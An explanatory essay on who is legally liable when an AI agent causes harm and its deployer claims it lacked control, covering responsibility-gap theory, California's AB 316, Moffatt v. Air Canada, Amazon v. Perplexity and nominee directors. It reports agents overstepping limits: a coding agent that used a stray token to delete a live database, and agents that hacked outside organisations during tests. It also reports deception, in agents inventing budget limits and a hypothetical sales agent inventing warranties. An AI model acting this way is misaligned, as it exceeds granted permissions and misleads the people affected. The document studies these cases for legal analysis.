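# Legal responsibility for AI agents whose deployers say they do not control them

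## The deployer's defence and the gap it opens

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. When an agent does harm, the obvious candidate for legal responsibility is the deployer, the person or company that set the agent running for its own purposes. Deployers can reply that they did not order the harmful act, did not know of it and could not have stopped it. Courts in the United States and England have long heard similar defences from company directors who held the office while someone else made the decisions, and from people who deliberately avoided learning what was in a suitcase they were carrying. The courts developed doctrines to deal with both, but it is still unclear how far those doctrines apply to a deployer who disclaims control of an AI agent.

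Businesses already run agents that browse the web, make purchases and deal with customers, and *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the question of who is liable to an injured consumer as wide open. The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. California's AB 316 addresses one version of the defence. After AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests in mid-2026, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found that nobody was quite sure who was liable.

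### What the deployer decides

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) contrasts a chatbot that tells a traveller which train to take from Paris to London with an agent that books the ticket. Most of the legal difficulty comes from this difference, because a human reads the chatbot's mistake before it does any harm. The agent can act because software called scaffolding connects its language model to web browsers, databases and other tools. Interface's policy brief on liability, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how loosely someone can state the goal, how wide a range of actions the system can take, and how far it changes its approach when circumstances change. Nobody specifies the steps in advance, so two runs of the same task can go differently.

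The developer is the company that built the model or the agent software, and it sets the safeguards and the standing instructions that apply to every request. The deployer, whom many writers call the "user", gives the agent its job. The third party is anyone the agent's actions affect, such as a customer, a rival, or a stranger whose server it logs into. That person chose neither the software nor the job and, as Interface points out, may not know they are dealing with an agent. The European Union's AI Act similarly separates deployers from developers, which it calls "providers", but *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) notes that the distinction does not help where the "deployer" is itself an agent without legal standing.

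Nearly all the legal argument is about five decisions the deployer makes. The deployer picks the agent's goal and grants its permissions, which are the accounts, files, money and tools the agent can use. It also decides which actions, if any, must wait for a human's approval, what records to keep, and whether to arrange a way of stopping the agent. Leaving a default setting alone counts as a decision too.

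Permissions are easy to get wrong. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials. While searching a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud hosting, and with it erased the volume where the live database was stored. Nobody had told the agent to do that, but someone had left the token, which had the power to delete the database, where the agent could read it.

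Approving an agent's actions and stopping it both take human attention, which deployers hoped to save. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of how governance professionals see agents, one practitioner insisted that a human must validate any change to machinery settings. Others said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and decision, and feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down.

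### The resale firm

In a hypothetical case, a small firm buys used cameras and resells them online. Its owner sets up an AI agent to write to customers, answer their questions and close sales. The goal is lawful and ordinary: to sell the stock at good prices. The agent software can hold each message until a human approves it, but the owner switches that setting off because reading every draft takes the time that the agent was supposed to save. The owner also keeps no records of the conversations.

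Sales go well for some months, but the agent falsely tells some buyers that a camera carries a year's warranty or that a technician has just serviced it. Those buyers pay more than the camera is worth and then pay for repairs. They still have the messages, though the firm doesn't. When they complain, the owner says, "I did not order it, I did not know, and I could not have stopped it."

### Three claims, three conditions

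*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists intention, foreseeability and control as the traditional conditions for moral and legal culpability. The owner's three sentences match these conditions almost word for word.

Crimes usually have a conduct element (what the defendant did) and a mental element (the defendant's state of mind while doing it). An owner who says "I did not order it" denies both, by claiming that the agent wrote the message and that the owner never wanted a false one. Krook describes a scenario of this kind, in which a user gives an agent a lawful objective and the agent goes beyond it and commits a crime.

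"I did not know" is, if true, a complete answer to a charge that requires knowledge. It is a much weaker answer to a negligence claim, where the question is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of this kind.

A deployer who says "I could not have stopped it" is denying control over the agent. To win damages for negligence, an injured person has to show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Interface expects this to be hard to prove in cases involving agents, because their behaviour is so difficult to predict or explain.

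One of the deployer's claims can fail even if the others are true. A landlord who knows that a stair is rotten will lose the case if someone falls through it, even though he did not order the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports Fraser and Suzor's view that accountability only makes sense where one entity has both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. On that view, a deployer could avoid accountability by disproving either one. But the paper adds that legal responsibility for agents and machines depends on foreseeability and on the precautions people took against foreseeable risks, neither of which requires anyone to have watched the harmful act happen.

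An owner's claim not to control an agent is stronger for a single message than for the setup that produced it. If an agent sends out a false warranty at two in the morning, the owner can truthfully say that they did not order that sentence, were asleep when it was sent, and could not have caught it. But when setting up the agent, the owner told it to sell cameras, could have found out with an hour's testing that it sometimes makes things up, and had an approval switch on the screen. Much of the law amounts to a choice between judging the owner on the message and judging them on the setup.

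### Levels of the mental element

Legal rules differ in the state of mind they require. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) illustrates several levels with the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict. If she makes no effort to anticipate and reduce the risks, she is negligent. If she is aware of a high risk to bystanders and sends it out anyway, she is reckless. If she sends it out because she wants to hurt them, she acts with malice, or in legal terms with intent. Knowledge is a level between recklessness and intent. Strict liability is the lowest level. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* explains that under strict liability, punishment or a duty to pay follows from the act alone, whatever the person's state of mind.

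| Level | What the rule asks | The resale owner |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did the person mean it to happen? | Tells the agent to invent warranties |
| Knowledge | Was the person aware that it was happening, or practically certain that it would? | Reads the invented warranties and lets the agent carry on |
| Recklessness | Did the person go ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk that they knew of? | Sees invented warranties in a trial run, then switches approvals off |
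| Negligence | Did the person take less care than a reasonable person would? | Never tests the agent or wonders what it might write |
| None (strict liability) | Did the act or the harm occur? | Tests thoroughly and checks messages, and one false warranty slips through |

"I did not order it" answers only the first row. "I did not know" also answers the second, but it leaves recklessness open, because recklessness concerns the risk rather than the particular message. "I could not have stopped it" matters most in the fourth row, and even there it works only if no reasonable precaution would have caught the false warranty. None of the three defences helps in the last row.

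The invented case doesn't specify what the owner had seen before switching approvals off. Whether the owner was reckless or negligent depends on this, and in a firm without records the main evidence may be the owner's own account.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the deployer's defence its philosophical form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control of the machine and accepts responsibility for what it does. If the machine does something outside the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, a householder who burns the house down with a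 candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

The division fails for learning machines, because no manual can list what a machine will do after it has learned. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a considerable loss. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation, and that nobody could have predicted or averted the failure. Errors are part of how such a system learns, so better programming will not remove them all. A human cannot always catch them either, because the machine may have better information than its operator or work too fast, or supervision may cost too much. Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control over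 the machine to take responsibility for what it does. He calls these cases the responsibility gap. Society can either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

An AI agent can raise the same problem without rewriting itself in use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability before machine learning, because so many people contribute to what an organisation does.

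The resale firm fits Matthias's argument less well than it first seems to. One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where there is no senior pathologist to check it. The resale firm's owner was available and could have given approval, though this would have taken time. Matthias's reply is that nobody would need the machine if every machine came with a human expert to control it. That is a fair point about the burden of supervision, but the owner could still have exercised control and preferred not to spend the time.

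### Blame and compensation

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and says so in his first footnote. Here it is better to separate blame from compensation. Königs makes this distinction within morality. In his terms, a person is responsible if others can justly blame her, and liable for damages if she has a duty to compensate the victim. The law has its own versions of both. There is a gap in blame when nobody deserves condemnation or punishment, and a gap in compensation when nobody has to make good the victim's loss.

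Either gap can exist without the other. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society covers the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other faultless accidents. Whenever a plainly guilty defendant has no money, someone is to blame but the loss goes uncompensated.

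The resale firm's customers mostly want their money back, but under negligence they would bear their own losses if the firm had been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm from agents. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would compensate the customers even if no one was at fault. Under strict liability, the firm would pay. Interface describes a compulsory insurance scheme for self-driving vehicles in the United Kingdom, where the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whichever party was best placed to prevent the accident.

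Compensating victims, however, does not by itself fully close any of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. The first is the gap in culpability, which Matthias had in mind. A gap in moral accountability opens when people cannot explain to one another what they did with the help of an opaque system, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis. A gap in public accountability opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, opens when people who build or use AI do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it. This description fits the resale owner rather well. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm.

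### Gaps that are rare, and gaps that people make

Several philosophers think that a careless human is usually responsible in the cases where Matthias saw a responsibility gap. Königs puts the point as a dilemma. Either a machine's autonomy excuses even negligent, reckless and malicious people, which is very hard to believe, or it excuses only people who took due care. If it excuses only careful people, believers in the gap must explain exactly when it occurs, and Königs thinks they have not done so. He doesn't rule gaps out, but he says they cannot plausibly arise where someone was careless or meant harm.

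The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) disputes the third claim with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of the accident, but he is still responsible because he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive. A deployer who knows what kinds of accident an autonomous system can cause and runs it anyway is in the same position, and one who doesn't know should have found out. On this view, a gap remains mainly where the harm was unforeseeable.

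Matthias and the handbook chapter disagree about how specific the deployer's knowledge has to be. Matthias argues that knowing an operator's error rate does not help with the question of responsibility, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. According to the handbook chapter, it is enough to know the kind of harm that may follow. The second view seems closer to how people judge risk elsewhere. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes does not know which one will crash, but few people would accept that as an excuse. Matthias's view still has some force when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, but this is not true of a false warranty from a sales agent.

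Kiener goes further and argues that many people are responsible where Matthias finds none. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. A blameless lorry driver who runs over a child, for example, still owes the parents an explanation. With AI, the engineers, testers and users may all owe an explanation, and sometimes an apology. But Kiener's argument is about morality and does not establish that any of them must pay, so it does not close the gap in compensation.

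Some apparent gaps in responsibility are created by the person who benefits from them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents to ships, which may be owned through shell companies in an uncooperative jurisdiction. In such cases a responsible person exists but the victim cannot reach them, so maritime law lets courts arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the judgment. The resale owner also became hard to hold responsible, but by simpler means. Keeping no records made "I did not know" true and hard to challenge, and switching approvals off made "I could not have stopped it" true of every message from then on.

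Interface would move liability the other way, toward developers, as the user's control shrinks. UK law does this for self-driving cars, where a person is not responsible for how the car drives itself. The argument is good where the deployer could not reasonably have had more control, and it puts pressure on the company best able to make the agent safer. It is weaker for the resale owner, who came closer than a passenger does to disabling the safeguards. A rule based only on how much control remained when the harm occurred would reward deployers for switching approvals off.

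## Whether a deployer can say the agent acted on its own

A deployer who says "I did not order it" usually adds that the agent acted on its own. If the camera firm had employed a human salesman who invented the warranties, this defense would fail for the owner. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and did not know about them. If the buyer proved that the salesman lied to make a sale, the firm would have to pay.

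A buyer misled by an AI agent has trouble showing that anyone lied. Vicarious liability passes one person's wrong on to another, so somebody must have committed a wrong. Fraud, for example, requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is true. The salesman knew, but software is not a legal person, so it owes no duties, nobody can sue it, and the law does not credit it with knowledge. Calling it an "agent" doesn't help, because in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American law, which classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

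A firm could therefore replace its salesman with software, sell the same cameras with the same falsehoods, and face less risk of a fraud claim. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, object that replacing a person with software should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Few people would defend the result, but there is disagreement over how to attribute the agent's actions to a human.

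### The agent as a tool

The simplest theory treats an act done with a tool as the act of whoever used it. Contract law already works roughly this way. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were agreeing to. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the intention needed for a contract lies in the decision to use the system for transactions. If the camera firm's agent sells a lens for half its value, the firm will usually have to honour the sale.

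The best-known case on false statements is a small one that began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares just after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within days, but did not get it.

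In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Press reports later attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it comes from Rivers's paraphrase. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

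Although the statement was the airline's, Moffatt still had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting loss. Rivers found carelessness because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline had also offered no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

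The decision binds no other court, and an airline with better evidence might have argued more strongly that it had taken care. The camera buyers could still bring almost the same claim, and an owner who never tested the agent would have little evidence of care. English law would treat the owner more harshly. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement leads someone into a contract must pay damages unless that party proves it reasonably believed the statement was true. An owner who did not know the agent was promising warranties could hardly prove that they believed those promises.

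The tool theory was enough for Moffatt's claim to succeed because he only had to prove carelessness. The theory treats the agent's words as the firm's, but it doesn't establish what anyone at the firm knew or intended. If Moffatt had needed to show that somebody at Air Canada knew the chatbot's answer was false, the theory would not have been enough.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An AI agent is a tool, and its user can be either the deployer or the developer, whose servers often keep steering the agent after the deployer has given it a job. A US federal appeals court considered which of the two acts in a case between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store and tried to block them. Perplexity chose not to send the identifying signal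 that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, set it aside on 4 August.

The federal statute punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who accesses Amazon when the Assistant shops there. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how they broke down the process. The browser on the user's own computer fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the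 next step, and the browser carries out that step. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

An earlier Supreme Court ruling defined access as entering a computer system, and the judges held that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's. They held that the Assistant had not either, because the statute's "whoever" means a person, which left the shopper as the one who had. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the ruling that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. *AI assistant or user?* (SCC Online, 2026) explains that they worried Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

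The shopper is the deployer here, because the shopper started the agent for their own purpose. The ruling therefore goes against a deployer who says that the act was the agent's. But the Assistant went to Amazon because these shoppers had asked it to, so the court did not have to consider an agent that goes somewhere its user never sent it. Suppose the camera firm's agent, told to research prices, finds a password and logs into a rival's private sales records. The tool theory implies that the firm accessed the records, but it is hard to say that the firm did so intentionally.

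The judges said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, for what the Assistant does. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they also did not decide whether the access was unauthorised or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the statute requires. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate its own users through its terms of service, so the shoppers may be breaching a contract rather than committing a crime. The ruling came on appeal from a preliminary order, and the case continues, though on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

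The largest open question is how much control a developer must have over an agent before the law treats the developer as the one acting. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that greater control over the agent, or direct contact between the developer's servers and the website, might change the answer. Many agents already run on the developer's machines. Wu gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which works on its own virtual computer. A shopper would notice little difference between that agent and Comet, but a court might find that a different party entered Amazon's system. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. Following this advice also makes it more likely that the agent's act will count as the deployer's.

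Wu would instead ask whose purpose the agent was serving. If it was doing the user's task, the user's permission to enter also covers the agent, wherever the servers are. If the developer was using the visit for its own purposes, the developer is responsible. This is a better test than the location of a server, but it assigns responsibility by purpose, so it doesn't clearly cover an act that neither the user nor the developer wanted, such as the deletion of the live database at PocketOS.

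### Objective standards for people who use agents

Ayres and Balkin accept that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and warn that rules requiring intention might shield their use from liability. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human actor, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program should instead have to act reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonableness, as it does of a trustee, they say using software should not lower the standard.

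Ayres and Balkin's main reason is that rules about a defendant's actual state of mind protect human liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), an online-threats case, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a mistaken conviction. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program cannot be frightened into silence.

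A program can't be scared away from lawful activities, but its deployer can, because the deployer is the one who pays the damages or goes to prison. This hardly matters in claims for money, since negligence law already holds careless people liable. It matters a lot for crimes. When a legislature punishes only people who acted knowingly, it exempts those who were merely careless, and the proposal would make them punishable whenever they used an AI program. Ayres and Balkin's two applications, defamation and copyright, mostly concern civil liability, where their case is strongest.

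It would also require new law. Ayres and Balkin mention a US Senate bill of December 2023 that would have made a similar change for securities violations involving AI. It would have removed the mental element and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Such a bill would be unnecessary if courts could already disregard the mental element in existing statutes.

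### The agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor who writes about corporate crime, proposes in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law treat some algorithms as employees of the companies that use them. An algorithm would count as employed if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be responsible for harm the algorithm causes, as it would be for harm caused by a human employee.

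The camera firm clearly benefits from its agent, but the owner denies that the firm controls it. Although the firm cannot alter the underlying model and does not read the messages, it chose the goal, granted the permissions and can switch the agent off. If those powers amount to substantial control, the agent counts as an employee under the proposal. The proposal works only with this broader meaning of control, because if control required a say in each message, the firm would avoid responsibility by having turned approvals off.

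Courts have long excused employers from liability when an employee sets work aside to pursue private business, known in the old cases as a frolic. An AI agent has no private business, so it is unclear what would count as a frolic. Gervais and Nay suggest that the agent's instructions could define the scope of its employment, and that a broad mandate would cover everything the agent does to carry it out. On this view, the false warranties fall within that scope because the agent made them up while selling cameras. The deletion at PocketOS probably does too, because the agent was trying to get past a problem with its credentials. This rule would be strict, but no stricter than the one for human staff.

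Existing employment rules do not already lead to this result, though Gervais and Nay write as if they do. The rule they quote makes an employer liable for an employee's tort, and a program cannot commit a tort. Even a court willing to call the agent an employee would have to find that somebody knew a warranty was false before it could call the warranty fraud. The agent, unlike a human salesman, has no knowledge that could count against the firm.

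### Intent read from behaviour

Gervais and Nay would infer the missing state of mind from what the agent does. They point out that judges and juries cannot observe a defendant's intent, so they infer it from conduct, especially conduct that persists and adapts when something gets in the way. American courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to the company. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law could treat an agent's behaviour as intentional for a particular purpose, such as a tort claim, without treating the agent as a person.

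They support this with two experiments. In fifty trials, they asked an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, file-permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent tried other methods, sometimes in another programming language, and never swapped its goal for another, even when it gave up. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents who had not been told to bluff invented budget limits and cited cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

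These are small tests in artificial settings. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, also designed much of the set-up, ran the trials and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is equally a reason for someone else to repeat the work. Still, inventing a budget limit is similar to inventing a warranty.

From such results, and from the case law, Gervais and Nay draw five factors that should make a court readier to treat an agent's behaviour as intentional:

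- how far the agent acts on its own initiative
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

All five can point the same way for two very different owners. Suppose one owner tells the agent never to mention warranties and tests it for a month, while another hopes it will lie and says nothing. Both agents then invent the same warranty in the same persistent way. A court cannot learn from the agents' behaviour which owner intended the lie, but it can learn that such lies are a foreseeable result of telling an agent to sell, which bears on both owners' duty to take care. Gervais and Nay reach a similar limit in criminal law. They refuse to attribute a guilty mind to the machine, and use its behaviour only as evidence of whether the people who deployed it knowingly took an unjustified risk.

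*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers a similar method, in which the system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request is too general to count as copying, and it isn't evidence that the user knew about the copying. Vicarious liability in copyright law requires the ability to supervise the agents, which the user lacks. Each of these three obstacles to liability corresponds to one of the camera owner's three sentences.

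Of the three stand-ins, the safety features seem the most useful against a deployer, because many of them depend on human decisions. The camera owner turned off approvals and kept no records, and a court can judge those choices without first deciding what the software's goal was.

### California's AB 316

California has legislated against the defence that an AI agent acted on its own. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, and the section has been in force since January 2026.

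Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The camera firm's agent clearly meets this definition, and Air Canada's chatbot would too if it worked by inference rather than from a fixed script.

Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff alleges caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The rule therefore covers both deployers and developers. The section is in the Civil Code, close to the general duty of ordinary care, and concerns harm to a plaintiff, so it applies to civil claims and would be of little use to a prosecutor.

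Subdivision (c) preserves most other arguments. Under (c)(1) a defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability." The wording is odd because the plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to prove causation and foreseeability. Under (c)(2) a defendant may present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which lets a court divide damages by each party's share of the blame. The camera owner can therefore argue that the developer sold an unreliable product. The owner presumably cannot assign a share to the agent, which is neither a person nor an entity in the legal sense.

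These exceptions were not in the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analysed in June 2025. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to that version because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system that bore on causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The enacted text protects evidence on those three subjects.

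The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence that AB 316 bars. The law most clearly affects the argument that the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation between the deployer and the harm. A defendant can sometimes escape liability because another person's free decision came in between, but under AB 316 an AI system's decision cannot have that effect. The owner may not argue that the agent decided to write it, but may still argue that no reasonable test would have shown that it might. The same expert could give much the same evidence for either argument, and courts will have to separate them.

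AB 316 also doesn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove, as one of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, stressed. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of a claim before the defendant needs a defence, a point the committee made in its analysis. Suppose a camera buyer in California sues for fraud, and the owner replies that nobody at the firm knew about the false warranty. Section 1714.46 allows this reply because it disputes the buyer's proof of knowledge and doesn't blame the agent. If the buyer sues for negligence instead, they don't have to prove knowledge, and the main issue is the owner's failure to test the agent. The legislature left the gap in the fraud claim, since closing it would have required attributing a state of mind to the owner or dropping the requirement to prove one.

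### Foreseeability and causation

Under AB 316, and in negligence cases generally, much of the argument will be about what the deployer could have foreseen and prevented. To prove causation, the plaintiff must usually show both that proper care would have prevented the harm and that it was the kind of harm that made the carelessness dangerous.

Both parts look easy to prove for the false warranties. The owner knows what warranties the firm gives and would have spotted an invented one in a draft, and loss to buyers is the expected result of a sales agent making things up. The PocketOS deletion is harder, because a human approving a long run of technical commands might well have approved the destructive one too. In that case, the lack of approvals did not cause the loss. The plaintiff would do better to base the claim on someone having left the access token within the agent's reach.

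Missing records make the first part harder to prove, but courts can sometimes infer that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew that inference and accepted Moffatt's figure. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw a similar inference when a defendant controls a system but cannot explain its behaviour. An owner who had saved no conversations could then lose because they were missing. A court does not have to draw the inference, though, so it helps the camera buyers that they kept their own messages.

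What a deployer ought to foresee also changes with the technology. Gervais and Nay argue that published tests of agents make it increasingly hard for deployers to claim that a kind of misbehaviour surprised them. Ayres and Balkin, by contrast, expect that some models may become so accurate that users can reasonably trust their output without checking, although in 2024 they thought this had not happened yet. Both views could be right, because a deployer might soon be entitled to trust an agent's arithmetic but still be careless to let it negotiate alone.

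### Acts that may leave nobody liable

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, said in September 2026 that the law can already hold someone liable for what an AI agent does. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, has warned that some acts leave nobody liable.

The chairman's confidence seems best justified in the commission's own field. Federal law forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission does not have to prove that a business meant to deceive anyone. A false warranty that misleads buyers can therefore be a deceptive practice even if the owner neither ordered it nor knew about it. Moffatt won his case for a related reason, because he had to show only that the company had been careless.

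Weil's warning applies to two other kinds of case. In one, the deployer and developer were both careful, but the agent still caused harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The victim then bears the loss unless liability is strict, and AB 316 expressly lets the deployer prove the facts that lead to that result.

In the other kind of case, the rule requires a guilty state of mind and nobody had one. An example is the earlier agent that was told to research prices and logged into a rival's records. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the agent cannot break the anti-hacking statute because it is not a person. The developer has not entered the rival's system if the developer's servers never connected to it. The owner may have entered the system through the agent, but did not mean to. The rival could still sue the owner for negligence if it can show carelessness and a kind of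 loss that negligence law compensates. To prove a guilty state of mind, a prosecutor would need evidence of what the owner knew, or deliberately avoided learning, about the agent before it began its research.

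## Nominee directors: holding the office without exercising control

A nominee director holds the office of director in name while another person makes the decisions. When the company cheats someone or collapses, the nominee tends to claim, like the camera firm's owner, to have known nothing because somebody else ran things. Courts rarely accept this. Anyone who becomes a director has a duty to learn what the company is doing and to supervise the people doing it, so not knowing is often itself a breach of duty. If deployers had a similar duty, a claimant would not have to prove what the owner knew about the agent.

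People appoint nominees for several reasons, many of them legal. ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* quotes one provider who offered customers anonymity and a way to place a company's "management and control" outside a high-tax country. Another said some clients feared jealous relatives or discrimination over their nationality. Singapore requires every company to have at least one resident director, so foreign owners hire one. Other nominees are relatives serving as a favour, and some stand in for someone a court has banned from running companies.

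### "I only lent my name"

Pritchard & Baird was a family-run reinsurance broker in New Jersey that passed money between insurance companies that shared risks. As the father withdrew from the business, his sons Charles Jr. and William began taking clients' money and recording it as "shareholders' loans". The loans had passed $12 million by the time the firm went bankrupt in 1975. The sons' mother, Lillian Pritchard, was a director and, after her husband's death, the largest shareholder. She had visited the office once, had never read the annual accounts and knew almost nothing about reinsurance. She took no interest in the business even after her husband warned her that Charles Jr. would have the shirt off his back. After her husband died, she was bedridden for six months and began to drink heavily.

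Pritchard & Baird's bankruptcy trustees sued its director Lillian Pritchard, who died before the trial. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld a judgment of about $10.4 million against her estate. The court refused to recognise a "dummy director" who holds the office without its duties. It said a director doesn't have to inspect the daily business, but must understand the basics of it, follow its general course and read its accounts. Someone without the necessary experience should acquire it or refuse the post. Pritchard & Baird's accounts were three or four sheets long, and they showed the loans and the shortfall in working capital growing together each year. *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (Kesten and Kraakman, 2025) describes the result as a minimum, objective duty of attentiveness. The duty is objective because the court compares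 the director with an ordinarily careful one, regardless of what this director knew or was capable of.

The trustees also had to show that an attentive director would have prevented the loss. The Supreme Court of New Jersey thought the sons' conduct was so blatant that an objection backed by a lawyer and the threat of a lawsuit would have stopped them. It contrasted the case with *Barnes v. Andrews* (1924), in which Judge Learned Hand held a figurehead director not liable although he had neglected his duties for eight months. That company had failed through general mismanagement, and nobody could say how much money he would have saved by paying attention. The court also discussed earlier cases in which directors were not liable because the money had gone in a single transaction, or within a few months, and proper attention would not have revealed the loss.

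### Delegating the work and keeping the duty

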